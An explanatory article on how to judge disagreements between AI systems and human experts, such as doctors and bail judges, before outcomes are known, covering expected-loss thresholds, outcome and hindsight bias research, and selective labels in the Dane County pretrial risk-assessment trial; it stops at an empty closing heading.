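# Judging disagreements between AI systems and human experts before the outcome is known

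## What it means to be right before the outcome is known

Doctors, judges, forecasters and military medics increasingly receive recommendations from AI systems, which sometimes conflict with their own judgment. Someone may then have to decide which was right before the outcome is known, or when it never will be. An *ex ante criterion* for judging a decision uses what the decision-maker could know at the time, while an *ex post criterion* uses what happened afterwards. The same decision can be right by one criterion and wrong by the other.

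A patient comes to a clinic with symptoms that carry a 10% chance of a serious condition. The AI system recommends referral to a specialist, but the doctor recommends sending the patient home. Suppose that missing the condition has a *loss* of 20, a needless referral has a loss of 1, and a correct decision has a loss of 0. The losses express how bad each error is compared with the other, so only their ratio matters.

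### Expected loss and the decision threshold

Referring is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, which has a probability of 90%. The expected loss of referring (each possible loss multiplied by its probability, then added up) is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Sending the patient home is a mistake only if the patient is ill, so its expected loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2.0. Referring has the lower expected loss, so on these numbers the AI is right and the doctor is wrong.

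The two options are equally good when the probability p satisfies 20p = 1 − p, so p = 1/(1 + 20), or about 4.8%. The clinic should refer the patient above this threshold and send them home below it. In medicine, this reasoning goes back to Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which also covers the option of ordering a test first. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the general formula for the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not.

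A correct calculation can still look bad afterwards. If one of ten such patients has the condition, the doctor's choice to send all ten home is correct nine times but loses 20 units, while the AI's choice to refer all ten is correct once but loses only 9. Someone who counts correct calls will therefore prefer the doctor. Someone who follows up a single patient will, nine times in ten, find a healthy person whom the AI would have referred unnecessarily.

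*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why accuracy in hindsight is a poor measure of a decision, and the ten patients illustrate both. The first is chance, since a doctor may correctly conclude from a photograph that melanoma is the most likely diagnosis and the patient may still have psoriasis. The second is that some errors do more harm than others, so following up a possible melanoma can be the better decision even when psoriasis is more likely. Once people know the result, they tend to judge the decision by it, which psychologists call outcome bias.

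Real clinics use thresholds of this kind. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England, set one for urgent cancer referrals in *Suspected cancer* (2015, last updated April 2026). Few recommendations in the previous guideline applied to risks below 5%. NICE chose 3% for the new one after its guideline group weighed the clinical downsides and financial cost of referring more people. By the formula, a 3% threshold implies that a missed cancer is about 32 times as bad as a needless referral.

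All of this assumes that the clinic wants the lowest expected loss. Helzner (2026), in *Measuring AI Decision Quality*, points out that other decision rules can give different answers, so an assessor has to state the rule before assessing anyone. A clinic that cared only about its worst possible loss would compare 1 with 20 and refer every patient whose risk was above zero. Minimizing expected loss is an instance of expected-utility theory, which also provides tests of whether a person's choices are consistent.

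### When each party has different facts

So far the AI and the doctor have had the same evidence. Now suppose the doctor, who is in the room with the patient, notices a reassuring sign that is missing from the AI's input, and that this sign lowers the probability to 3%. Sending the patient home now has a lower expected loss than referral, 0.6 against 0.97, so the doctor is right given what the doctor knows. The AI's recommendation is also right given its *information set*, meaning the facts available to it at the moment of decision, because those facts still support 10%, and at 10% referral is the better choice.

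| Probability of the condition | Expected loss of referring | Expected loss of sending home | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 2.00 | Refer |
| 6% | 0.94 | 1.20 | Refer |
| 4.8% | 0.95 | 0.95 | Equal |
| 3% | 0.97 | 0.60 | Send home |

If the doctor's extra fact lowered the risk only to the 6% in the table, the doctor would know more than the AI and should still refer. Their probabilities would differ, but both would recommend referral, so the case would fall outside the *disagreement set*, the cases in which the AI and the expert recommend different things.

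In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) turn this observation into a theorem. They define *boundary regret* as the loss from keeping to the AI's action after learning what the human has seen. They prove that the value of consulting the human equals the average boundary regret over everything the human might report.

The clinic example can serve as a check. Suppose half of all patients like this one have the reassuring sign. Their risk is 3% and the average across both halves is 10%, so patients without the sign have a risk of 17%. A clinic that never looks for the sign refers everybody, at an expected loss of 0.9 per patient. A clinic that looks sends half of them home at an expected loss of 0.6 and refers the rest at 0.83, which averages 0.715. Looking therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.185 per patient. Boundary regret gives the same figure, since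 it is 0.97 − 0.6 = 0.37 for the half whose treatment changes and zero for the others, which averages 0.185.

Shah and colleagues also measured how much the threshold for action matters. They paired an AI classifier of chest X-rays with five radiologists and selected the 10% of cases in which the classifier and radiologist disagreed most. With a threshold of one half, the radiologist's reading made no difference to the best action in 11.2% of those cases on average. Raising the threshold to five sixths, with the same radiologists, images and classifier, increased the share to 97.4%.

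### Which facts should count

"Right on its own information" is a lenient standard because a party can have poor information through its own fault. In *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent*, Kiesewetter (2011) describes a doctor whose careful reading of the evidence favours treatment A, but A would kill the patient and B would cure him. She ought to give B if we judge by all the facts, but A if we judge by her beliefs or by the evidence available to her.

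People's beliefs don't match the available evidence when they have overlooked or ignored something. Kiesewetter objects that the belief standard would let people escape an obligation by not believing an inconvenient truth, even if they had overwhelming evidence for it. In the clinic, a doctor who skipped a question that any colleague would have asked may be right given what she knew but wrong given what she should have found out. The duty to find out seems to extend to cases where the time and trouble of looking for the sign amount to less than the 0.185 units. In those cases, whoever can look should do so before deciding. An AI system with no access to the examination room cannot look, so any blame for the missing information belongs to the people who chose its inputs.

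Judging by all the facts has a different defect, which is that nobody can follow that standard at the time. Kiesewetter takes an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson in which a physician, Jill, is treating a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, but she has no way to tell which is which. Jill knows that A is not the best drug given all the facts, but it is still the only responsible choice.

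Kolodny and MacFarlane's *Ifs and Oughts* (2010) describes a version in which the losses can be counted. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts as flood water rises, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. Blocking the miners' shaft saves all ten, blocking the other drowns all ten, and blocking neither drowns one. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one loses five lives on average, while blocking neither loses one. Blocking neither is therefore right, although someone who knew where the miners were would never do it.

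Advice is harder to explain under the evidence standard. If a colleague who knows that C is the cure tells Jill that she ought to give C, the colleague seems to be answering Jill's own question correctly, even though Jill's evidence up to then favoured A. Kiesewetter's reply depends on when a judgment about what she ought to do applies. For clinicians, the example is a reason to exchange facts while the decision is still open, because it does little for a patient that both parties were right on their own information if one could have told the other what they were missing.

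### Why the recommendations differ

The AI and the doctor can disagree for reasons other than a missing fact. They might have the same information but estimate different probabilities, the AI 10% and the doctor 3%. Or they might agree on 10% but disagree about how bad each mistake would be. A doctor who thinks a missed case is only five times as bad as a needless referral has a referral threshold of 1/(1 + 5), about 16.7%, and by that standard is right to send the patient home.

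*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separates the first two sources. In it, 227 radiologists read some chest X-rays with an AI system's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither. The AI had only the X-rays. The clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, so they could use facts that the AI lacked. The AI's predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, although those predictions were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors in combining evidence. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and they treated them as independent of their own readings, although both came partly from the same X-ray. The researchers' model also allows for differing losses, since each radiologist's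 threshold depends on how that person weighs a false alarm against a missed case.

Disagreement among physicians also points to missing information. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) studied a dataset in which physicians judge AI answers to health questions. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. They split on 28.0% where the question lacked context or had ambiguous wording. Where the only uncertainty was real medical uncertainty, they split on 13.4%, about the same as the 13.2% for questions with no uncertainty. But these categories explain only about 3% of the variation, and most of the disagreement has no identified cause.

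What an outcome could settle depends on the source:

- **Different information.** The parties can usually resolve this without any outcome. The doctor reports the sign, and if the AI's estimate then falls to 3%, the dispute is over.
- **Different probabilities from the same information.** One outcome is weak evidence. A healthy patient is only 1.08 times as likely if the true risk is 3% as if it is 10% (0.97 against 0.90). An ill patient is 3.3 times as likely at 10%, which favours the AI without proving it right. Results for a few hundred similar patients would separate the two estimates, provided that the parties agree on which patients are similar.
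- **Different losses.** No number of outcomes is enough. Follow-up can show how much damage a missed case does to health. It cannot show how many needless referrals are worth accepting to prevent that damage.

### What serves as the correct answer

To score either party against the facts, someone has to supply the answer that counts as correct, called the *reference label*. Many researchers call it "ground truth", a phrase from meteorology, where it means observations made directly on the ground instead of by remote sensing. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, ask authors to write "reference standard" instead, because in medicine the label is often an expert's annotation and may be uncertain.

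Some disputes can be checked immediately. Shah and colleagues verified their theorem in Lean 4, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. This can settle a dispute over whether the theorem follows from its assumptions, because the proof contains all the relevant evidence. A biopsy can also give an early answer, because the disease is present or absent in the tissue on the day of the decision. But pathologists have to interpret the tissue, and Borgohain and Mariathas cite agreement among them of 75.3% on breast biopsies and 48% on borderline ones. Even a perfect biopsy would show only whether the patient was ill, not whether 10% was a sound estimate the day before.

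In other disputes, there is nothing to inspect. No one can yet check a prediction that a patient will have a stroke within five years. Agarwal and colleagues note that most chest diseases have no definitive test, so they combined the assessments of five experienced radiologists and defined accuracy as agreement with the combined assessment. Expert panels like this also have problems.

Sometimes a category has no exact boundary. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, discusses multiple myeloma, a blood cancer diagnosed partly by the percentage of plasma cells in the bone marrow. Specialists disagree about whether a borderline cell is a plasma cell, and Gitau argues that neither side is simply wrong, because they apply slightly different versions of a standard that nobody has fully written down. For such labels, 94% accuracy means that an AI system agrees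 with a professional consensus 94% of the time.

Labeling decisions by their outcomes avoids the problem of experts disagreeing, but it lets luck affect the labels. *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Helzner, 2026) gives the example of an insurance claim that a clerk or a program routes to ordinary handling. If the claim never becomes expensive, the decision may be labeled "correct" even if it was careless.

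Changing the label on a case can later reverse the verdict on who was right in a disagreement. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 high-school students judge 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI assistant. By the labels in the images' public repository, the assistant raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the same images without seeing those labels. They placed 23 in an indeterminate grade, and on the other 27 the students' accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8% with the assistant, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The new graders also found disease in five of the 25 images that the repository listed as healthy. A student who had rejected the assistant's "healthy" on one of those five would be wrong by the old labels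 and right by the new ones. The graders had agreed only modestly with one another before they met to discuss the difficult images, and the paper presents their labels as a competing reference, without claiming that they are better than the old ones.

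## How knowing the outcome changes the verdict

Suppose the doctor in the clinic example sends the patient home, and the patient turns out to have the serious condition. Anyone who later reviews the disagreement knows something that neither the doctor nor the AI system knew, which makes two errors likely. *Outcome bias* is rating the same decision, made on the same information, as better or worse because of how it turned out. A reviewer with this bias can accept that the risk was 3% and still think less of the doctor. *Hindsight bias* is overestimating, after learning the outcome, how predictable it was. It leads a reviewer to conclude that the risk must have looked higher than 3% all along.

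### The 1988 experiments

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, isolated outcome bias by telling people the odds. In their first of five experiments, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician chose to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. They were told the risk was 8% in both versions, so the outcome gave them no new information about the risk the physician had taken.

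Across all matched pairs, the students rated successes 0.70 points higher than failures. They rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of pairs and lower in 9.3%. Each student saw both versions, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven had still favoured the successes. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated successes higher.

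The students may have credited the physician with knowledge missing from the description. The third experiment avoided this problem by using money and a fair roulette wheel, where nobody can know more than the odds. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of winning $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The gamble's result also affected their ratings when he turned it down. They rated taking the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

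That last result matters for disagreements with AI because following one recommendation usually means rejecting the other. If the patient the doctor sent home turns out to be ill, people judge the doctor more harshly and also see the rejected referral as wise.

In Baron and Hershey's fifth experiment, outcome bias led people to prefer the worse decision-maker. The experiment asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing card decks for both of them, and that a red card would win them $20 each. The classmate could choose an ordinary deck, half red and half black, or a "mystery deck" of unknown composition. In two of the four versions, the classmate tried the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes more sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck holds few red ones, than after a red card. The classmate who lost had therefore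 decided better than the classmate who won. But after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 less.

Baron and Hershey suggest several causes of this effect. Judging decisions by results is a useful rule when little else is known, and people may still use it when they know everything relevant. Some participants treated luck as a lasting trait, and one wrote that a good outcome showed the physician "has good luck with his decisions". An outcome may also draw attention to the arguments that fit it. For example, a death on the operating table may draw attention to the risk of surgery. The researchers tested this last idea by asking people to rate the importance of each argument. It held for only some types of decision, so it explains at most part of the effect.

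### A larger replication

Twenty students are too few to measure an effect precisely. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online. They publicly registered their hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand. Each participant saw only one version, as a real reviewer would. The physician's decision scored 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision himself, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations. Both differences are large by psychology's usual conventions, but they come from a single scenario.

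Participants in the replication differed from those in the original study on whether outcomes should count. Only 44 said they should not, and those 44 still rated the successful operation higher, by 0.64 standard deviations, with a wide margin of error. Most of the others said that outcomes should count. They answered that question after giving their rating, so some may have been defending it. Even so, many participants in 2023 seem not to have accepted the standard that the 1988 students accepted but mostly failed to follow. An instruction to ignore the outcome would therefore need to come with a reason.

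### Expert reviewers

Professional training does not remove the effect. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, gave 112 practising anesthesiologists 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Each reviewer saw only one version of each case, according to Cooper, in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*.

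Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. A reviewer might reasonably suspect that a permanent injury reflects a lapse missing from the summary, but that suspicion would have to be strong to justify a shift of about 30 points.

Outcome bias can also make experts appear to agree. Cooper describes a related study in which pairs of reviewers independently judged the same malpractice claims. They agreed only slightly when the injury was temporary and fairly well when it was permanent. They may have agreed more about permanent injuries because both reviewers tended to condemn care that had ended badly.

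Every reviewer in these studies was told an outcome, so the studies cannot show whether bad outcomes lower ratings or good ones raise them. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) also tested reviewers without an outcome. They sent four cases to 191 Dutch physicians, mostly in emergency medicine, and randomly varied whether the physician read about a good outcome, a bad one or none.

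In a case of abdominal pain that the researchers had chosen as an example of good care, 84% of physicians called the care adequate when they didn't know the outcome, and 88% did when they knew it was good. Only 44% did when they knew it was bad. Knowing of a good outcome made physicians more lenient in a chest-pain case chosen as an example of poor care, which 24% called adequate, compared with 8% of those who knew no outcome and 5% of those who knew of a bad one. The outcome made no difference in a headache case with excellent care.

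The same bias affects the marks of doctors in training. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, 62 supervisors of general-practice residents in Rotterdam scored diagnostic decisions from 1 to 10. The case descriptions differed only in their final sentence, which gave the outcome. The average score was 6.26 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one, on a scale where 5 or less meant insufficient.

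One group of studies suggests instead that the outcome has little effect on the verdict. *Physician surveys could be used in malpractice cases* (2002), an article in a trade newsletter, describes research at the University of Iowa in which physicians read one-page summaries of malpractice cases. When the researchers altered some of the cases, changing the patient's outcome hardly affected the share of physicians who favoured referral to a specialist, while changing the symptoms affected it substantially. Most respondents defended a doctor whose patient had died of a heart attack after unusual symptoms, but about 80% faulted a doctor who had missed appendicitis in a woman who survived.

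The comparison between those two patients proves little, because the cases differed in much more than their outcomes. The altered versions are better evidence, but there were only three, based on two cases, compared with 21 pairs in the anesthesiology study. The questions also differed, since Caplan and colleagues asked for an overall verdict on the care and the Iowa team asked whether the patient should have been referred. A physician can answer the second question by going back to the symptoms, which may be why the outcome mattered less in the Iowa study. No study has compared the two questions directly.

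Reviewers can recognize poor care without knowing the outcome. Graber, Hartz and colleagues (2005), in *An Alternative Method of Determining Standard of Care in Alleged Cases of Malpractice*, surveyed physicians about a real lawsuit using a summary that stopped a few hours before the patient died. Of the 18 community physicians who replied, 16 judged the care to be below standard, as did all 16 academic physicians. Hiding the outcome is not always this easy, because jurors usually know it before they hear any evidence and an AI system's training data may include it.

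### When an algorithm made the decision

In an investment experiment reported in *Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025), outcome bias appeared whether a person or an algorithm had made the decision. One participant, the principal, delegated a risky financial decision to another, the agent, who could make it personally or use an algorithm. The principal then rewarded or penalized the agent, in some cases before learning how the investment had performed and in others afterwards. Agents did not change their use of the algorithm, or the risks they took, based on whether they would be judged before or after the result was known.

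*Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) reports an experiment in which people delegated a task to either another person or an artificial agent. Observers judged both kinds of delegation alike after good outcomes, but after bad outcomes they judged the delegator less harshly if a machine had caused the failure. If the same holds in clinics, doctors who follow a mistaken AI recommendation may be blamed less than they would be for an equally reasonable mistake of their own.

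Both experiments concern delegation, where only one party decides. Neither had a person and an algorithm disagree about the same case, so they do not measure how far knowing the outcome would shift a reviewer from one side to the other.

### Whether learning from the outcome can be rational

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias Is Not a Bias* (2019) that people are often right to raise their estimate of how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. On this view, the outcome is evidence of what information was available beforehand, which a reviewer may not fully know. It is also evidence of what that information supported, because a reviewer who has every fact can still misjudge how strongly those facts support a conclusion.

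Learning the outcome can give a reviewer reason to revise their estimate of what the earlier evidence supported, even though that evidence has not changed. This reasoning assumes that evidence tends to point towards the truth and that no reviewer can be certain of having weighed it correctly. Suppose a reviewer reads a patient's file, puts the risk of illness at 5% and then learns that the patient was ill. If 5% was a mistake, it is now more likely to have been too low than too high, so the reviewer should raise their estimate of the risk the file supported.

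Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be a clue to facts that only the decision-maker knew, as distinct from facts the reviewer shares. They consider it reasonable to suspect that a decision was bad if the reviewer knows only that it ended in disaster.

Mikkel Gerken, also a philosopher, has replied to Hedden. Separately, the experiments suggest that Hedden's argument applies only when there is some doubt about what the evidence supported. A fair roulette wheel with an 80% chance of winning leaves no such doubt, and one spin cannot change those odds, yet participants still rated the loser lower. Baron and Hershey concede that participants may not have believed what they were told, but disbelieving it without a reason would also be an error. Hedden's argument can therefore excuse a good deal of hindsight bias without excusing outcome bias.

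The second limit is on the size and direction of the change. A rational reviewer's estimate before learning the outcome must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome seemed. So if a bad outcome would raise the estimate, a good outcome must lower it. Plaum and colleagues asked their physicians how likely a bad outcome had been in each case, so a rough check is possible.

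| Case | After a good outcome | No outcome given | After a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | 7.4% | 6.6% | 8.0% |
| Abdominal pain | 20.0% | 14.9% | 32.4% |
| Trauma | 31.5% | 32.1% | 43.5% |
| Chest pain | 38.2% | 49.2% | 62.2% |

The chest-pain figures fit Hedden's account well. The weighted average is 0.492 × 62.2 + 0.508 × 38.2, or about 50%, close to the 49.2% given by physicians who didn't know the outcome. A rise from 49.2% to 62.2% after a bad outcome is rational only for a reviewer who was very unsure of the right figure. The rise should equal the variance of the reviewer's uncertainty divided by the initial estimate, so a rise of 13 points implies a standard deviation of about 25 points.

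In the abdominal-pain case, physicians who knew the outcome was good gave an average estimate of 20.0%, and those who knew it was bad gave 32.4%. Both are higher than the 14.9% from physicians who did not know the outcome. If hindsight were reasonable, 14.9% would be a weighted average of the other two estimates, which is impossible because it is lower than both. If a bad outcome justified the rise to 32.4%, a good one should have lowered the estimate to about 12%, which is below the good-outcome group's margin of error (15.5% to 24.4%). This check is loose because it compares the averages of different physicians and each average is uncertain, but it suggests that the same people's hindsight can be reasonable in one case and excessive in another.

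### How much one outcome proves

The same rule gives an exact answer for the clinic. Assume that the AI and the doctor have the same information, that the AI says 10% and the doctor 3%, that one of these figures is right, and that a reviewer initially finds them equally credible. If the patient is ill, the reviewer's confidence in the AI's figure should become

0.5 × 0.10 / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.03) ≈ 77%.

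If the patient is well, it should become

0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.97) ≈ 48%.

The difference arises because the AI and the doctor both expected the patient to be healthy, but the doctor gave illness a lower probability. If the patient is healthy, both predictions were nearly right, so the outcome gives little reason to prefer either one. If the patient is ill, both predictions were off, and the doctor's was further off.

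These numbers depend on how credible the reviewer found each figure at the start. A reviewer with good reason to find the doctor's figure three times as credible as the AI's would start out 25% confident in the AI's figure, and learning that the patient was ill would raise that to only 53%.

The outcome also changes the risk the clinic should expect for the next similar patient. A reviewer who considers 10% and 3% equally likely to be the true risk should estimate it at 6.5%. If this patient turns out to be ill, the estimate rises to 8.4%, and if the patient is well, it falls to 6.4%. All three estimates are above the referral threshold of 4.8%, so neither result should change the clinic's practice. It would take 15 healthy patients in a row to bring the estimate below the threshold.

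Deciding between the AI's figure of 10% and the doctor's 3% takes many similar patients, because each ill patient multiplies the odds in favour of the AI's figure by only 3.33 and each healthy one multiplies them by 0.93. In natural logarithms, an ill patient adds 1.204 and a healthy one subtracts 0.075. If the true risk is 10%, the average gain per patient is 0.1 × 1.204 − 0.9 × 0.075, or about 0.053. Reaching odds of 20 to 1, a total of 2.996, therefore takes about 57 patients on average. If the true risk is 3%, reaching the same odds in the doctor's favour takes about 82, because ill patients, who shift the odds most, are rarer.

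Actual results can differ widely from those averages by chance. Among 57 patients with a true risk of 10%, six or more will be ill about half the time, which gives odds of at least 30 to 1 in favour of the AI's figure. About one time in six, three or fewer will be ill, and the evidence will slightly favour the doctor's figure, even though it is wrong. With 200 patients, the chance of reaching 20 to 1 rises to about nine in ten. The comparison also requires the clinic to learn the outcome for every patient, including those it sends home, which it often does not.

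A single outcome can be much more informative when the two estimates are further apart. The next table keeps the doctor's estimate at 3% and again starts with equal confidence in both parties.

| AI's estimate | Confidence in the AI's figure if the patient is ill | Confidence in the AI's figure if the patient is well |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 48% |
| 20% | 87% | 45% |
| 50% | 94% | 34% |
| 90% | 97% | 9% |

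In the last row, a single patient's outcome nearly settles the disagreement, whether the patient turns out to be ill or well. If the doctor had said that the condition was impossible, one ill patient would refute that. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the probabilities that the two parties gave to the event that happened, so a reviewer can work it out only if both stated a probability, not just "refer" or "send home".

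Baron and Hershey note that an outcome doesn't show how much the decision-maker valued each result, so even the right probability would not settle a dispute about losses. If the patient in the original dispute turns out to be ill, that justifies moving from even odds to 10 to 3 in favour of the AI's figure. To call the doctor careless, a reviewer would need to base the charge on what the doctor knew, or should have found out, that day.

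## Outcomes that are missing or found only on one side

A clinic can try to follow up the patients it sends home, but a court that jails someone before trial cannot find out how that person would have behaved if released. If an algorithm recommended release and the judge refused, no later event will show which was right. Researchers call this problem *selective labels* because an earlier decision selects which cases have an outcome to check.

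When an algorithm and a judge disagree about whether to jail someone, the outcome is missing only if the judge chooses jail, because no one can observe what the person would have done if released. If the judge releases someone the algorithm would have jailed, a new arrest counts in the algorithm's favour and the absence of one counts in the judge's. Scoring both on released people alone would favour the judge, because it would leave out all of the judge's needless detentions.

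More than 60% of Americans live in places where courts use risk assessment tools before trial, according to Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. Lenders never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes can mislead regulators. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and a system could seem to meet that requirement because its worst errors were never observed.

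### The Dane County trial

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows how much researchers can learn despite the missing outcomes. At a first court appearance there, a judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the person without payment. Some people given cash bail pay it and go free, so the missing outcome is how someone given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

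The algorithm was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points formula based on age and criminal history. It scores the risk that a person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime, and a second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a computer calculated the PSA for every case, but the judge saw it in only a random half. Judges could also have information that the PSA lacked, such as a police affidavit or a defence lawyer's account of the person's job and family.

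In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. They present the results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings. They define a correct decision by what the arrested person would do if released on a signature bond, which gives four possibilities. The table uses new arrests as the outcome.

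| Judge's decision | Person would have no new arrest if released | Person would have a new arrest if released |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Correct, loss 0 | Missed arrest, loss 1 |
| Cash bail | Needless bail, loss ℓ | Correct, loss 0 |

The number ℓ is how bad a needless bail is compared with a missed arrest. The expected loss is the share of cases that are missed arrests plus ℓ times the share that are needless bails. If ℓ is 1, the expected loss is the ordinary error rate.

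### Why the difference is known when the error rates are not

Imai (2025), one of the researchers, gave the raw counts in a talk also called *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* Without the PSA, the judge decided 943 cases and gave 705 people signature bonds. Of those, 211 had a new arrest and 494 did not, so missed arrests were 22.4% of all cases. The other 238 people got cash bail, which could have been needless for any number of them, from none to all. The judge's error rate was therefore somewhere between 22.4% and 47.6%.

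With the PSA, the judge decided 948 cases and again gave 705 signature bonds, after which 202 people had a new arrest and 503 did not. By the same reasoning, the error rate was between 21.3% and 46.9%. The two ranges overlap almost completely, so they don't seem to show whether the PSA helped.

Randomization solves the problem. Let q be the share of all arrestees who would have no new arrest if released. Each of these people gets either a signature bond or a needless bail, so the share of needless bails is q minus the share released without a new arrest. That second share is 494/943, or 52.4%, without the PSA and 503/948, or 53.1%, with it. Nobody knows q, but because chance decided which cases came with a PSA, q should be the same in both groups, apart from sampling error. It therefore cancels when one share is subtracted from the other:

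(q − 53.1%) − (q − 52.4%) = −0.7 percentage points.

| Assumed value of q | Needless bail, judge alone | Needless bail, judge with PSA | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.6% | 1.9% | −0.7 |
| 65% | 12.6% | 11.9% | −0.7 |
| 75% | 22.6% | 21.9% | −0.7 |

The argument also requires that the PSA affect arrestees only through the judge's decision. If a judge told arrestees their scores and this changed how they behaved, q would differ between the groups. The trial guarded against this by not telling arrestees whether the judge had seen a PSA.

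Missed arrests also fell, by 1.1 points, so the total error rate was about 1.7 points lower with the PSA. But the margin of error on these raw counts is about 7 points either way, so the result is compatible with a modest benefit, a modest harm or no effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjusted for the arrestees' characteristics, found no significant improvement in either kind of error.

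The judge paid some attention to the PSA, departing from its recommendation in 30.1% of cases when it was not provided and 24.5% when it was. The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), also found modest changes in decisions. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, the share given signature bonds fell from 58% to 45%. But 28% of people had a new arrest when the PSA was available and 27% when it was not, a difference that chance could easily produce.

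### The algorithm on its own

No group in the trial had its bail set by the PSA alone, so the cancellation does not work for that comparison. The researchers do know what the PSA recommended in every case. These are the 943 cases in which the judge did not see it:

| PSA recommendation | Judge's decision | Cases | Behavior on a signature bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | Seen |
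| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | Seen |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | Not seen |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | Not seen |

Where the PSA and the judge agree, they are right or wrong together, so only the 284 disagreements affect the comparison. The outcome is known in 195 of them. If 30% of those 195 people were arrested again, the same rate as among everyone the judge released, the PSA would have been right in 58 of these cases and the judge in 137.

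Either the PSA or the judge could be right about the other 89. If none of those people would have had a new arrest, the PSA was right in 147 disagreements and the judge in 137. If all of them would have, the judge was right in 226 and the PSA in 58. On these figures, the PSA's error rate is between 1 point lower than the judge's and 18 points higher. More data of the same kind would not narrow that range, because it would have the same gaps. Randomization can narrow it somewhat, because judges who saw the PSA overruled its recommendations of release less often, which revealed outcomes for more people like those 89.

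The same figures support a firmer conclusion about needless bail. The PSA would have imposed it in 137 of the 195 cases, while the judge imposed it in at most 89 of the others, so the PSA is worse by at least 48. The judge missed 58 arrests and the PSA would have missed anywhere from 0 to 89, so the figures don't show which is worse on missed arrests.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone would have produced substantially more needless bail than the judge, with no clear difference in missed arrests. The evidence favours the judge if needless bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed arrest. Below that ratio the comparison is ambiguous, and it does not favour the PSA at any ratio they tested, from 0.01 to 100. Someone who considers a missed arrest the worse error therefore cannot conclude from this trial that the judge was better.

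The researchers also gave a language model, Llama 3, the facts that the PSA uses and asked it to choose release or cash bail for each person. It too would have imposed substantially more needless bail than the judge in every subgroup, again with no clear difference in missed arrests.

This is weak evidence about language models in general. Llama 3 is far behind the models of 2026, the researchers report only one prompt, and the model was not given a police affidavit or lawyer's statement. The researchers told it to set bail if the risks were "too high" but didn't define how high that was. The model may therefore have been harsh because it used a low threshold, rather than because it predicted poorly.

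### What counts as a correct bail decision

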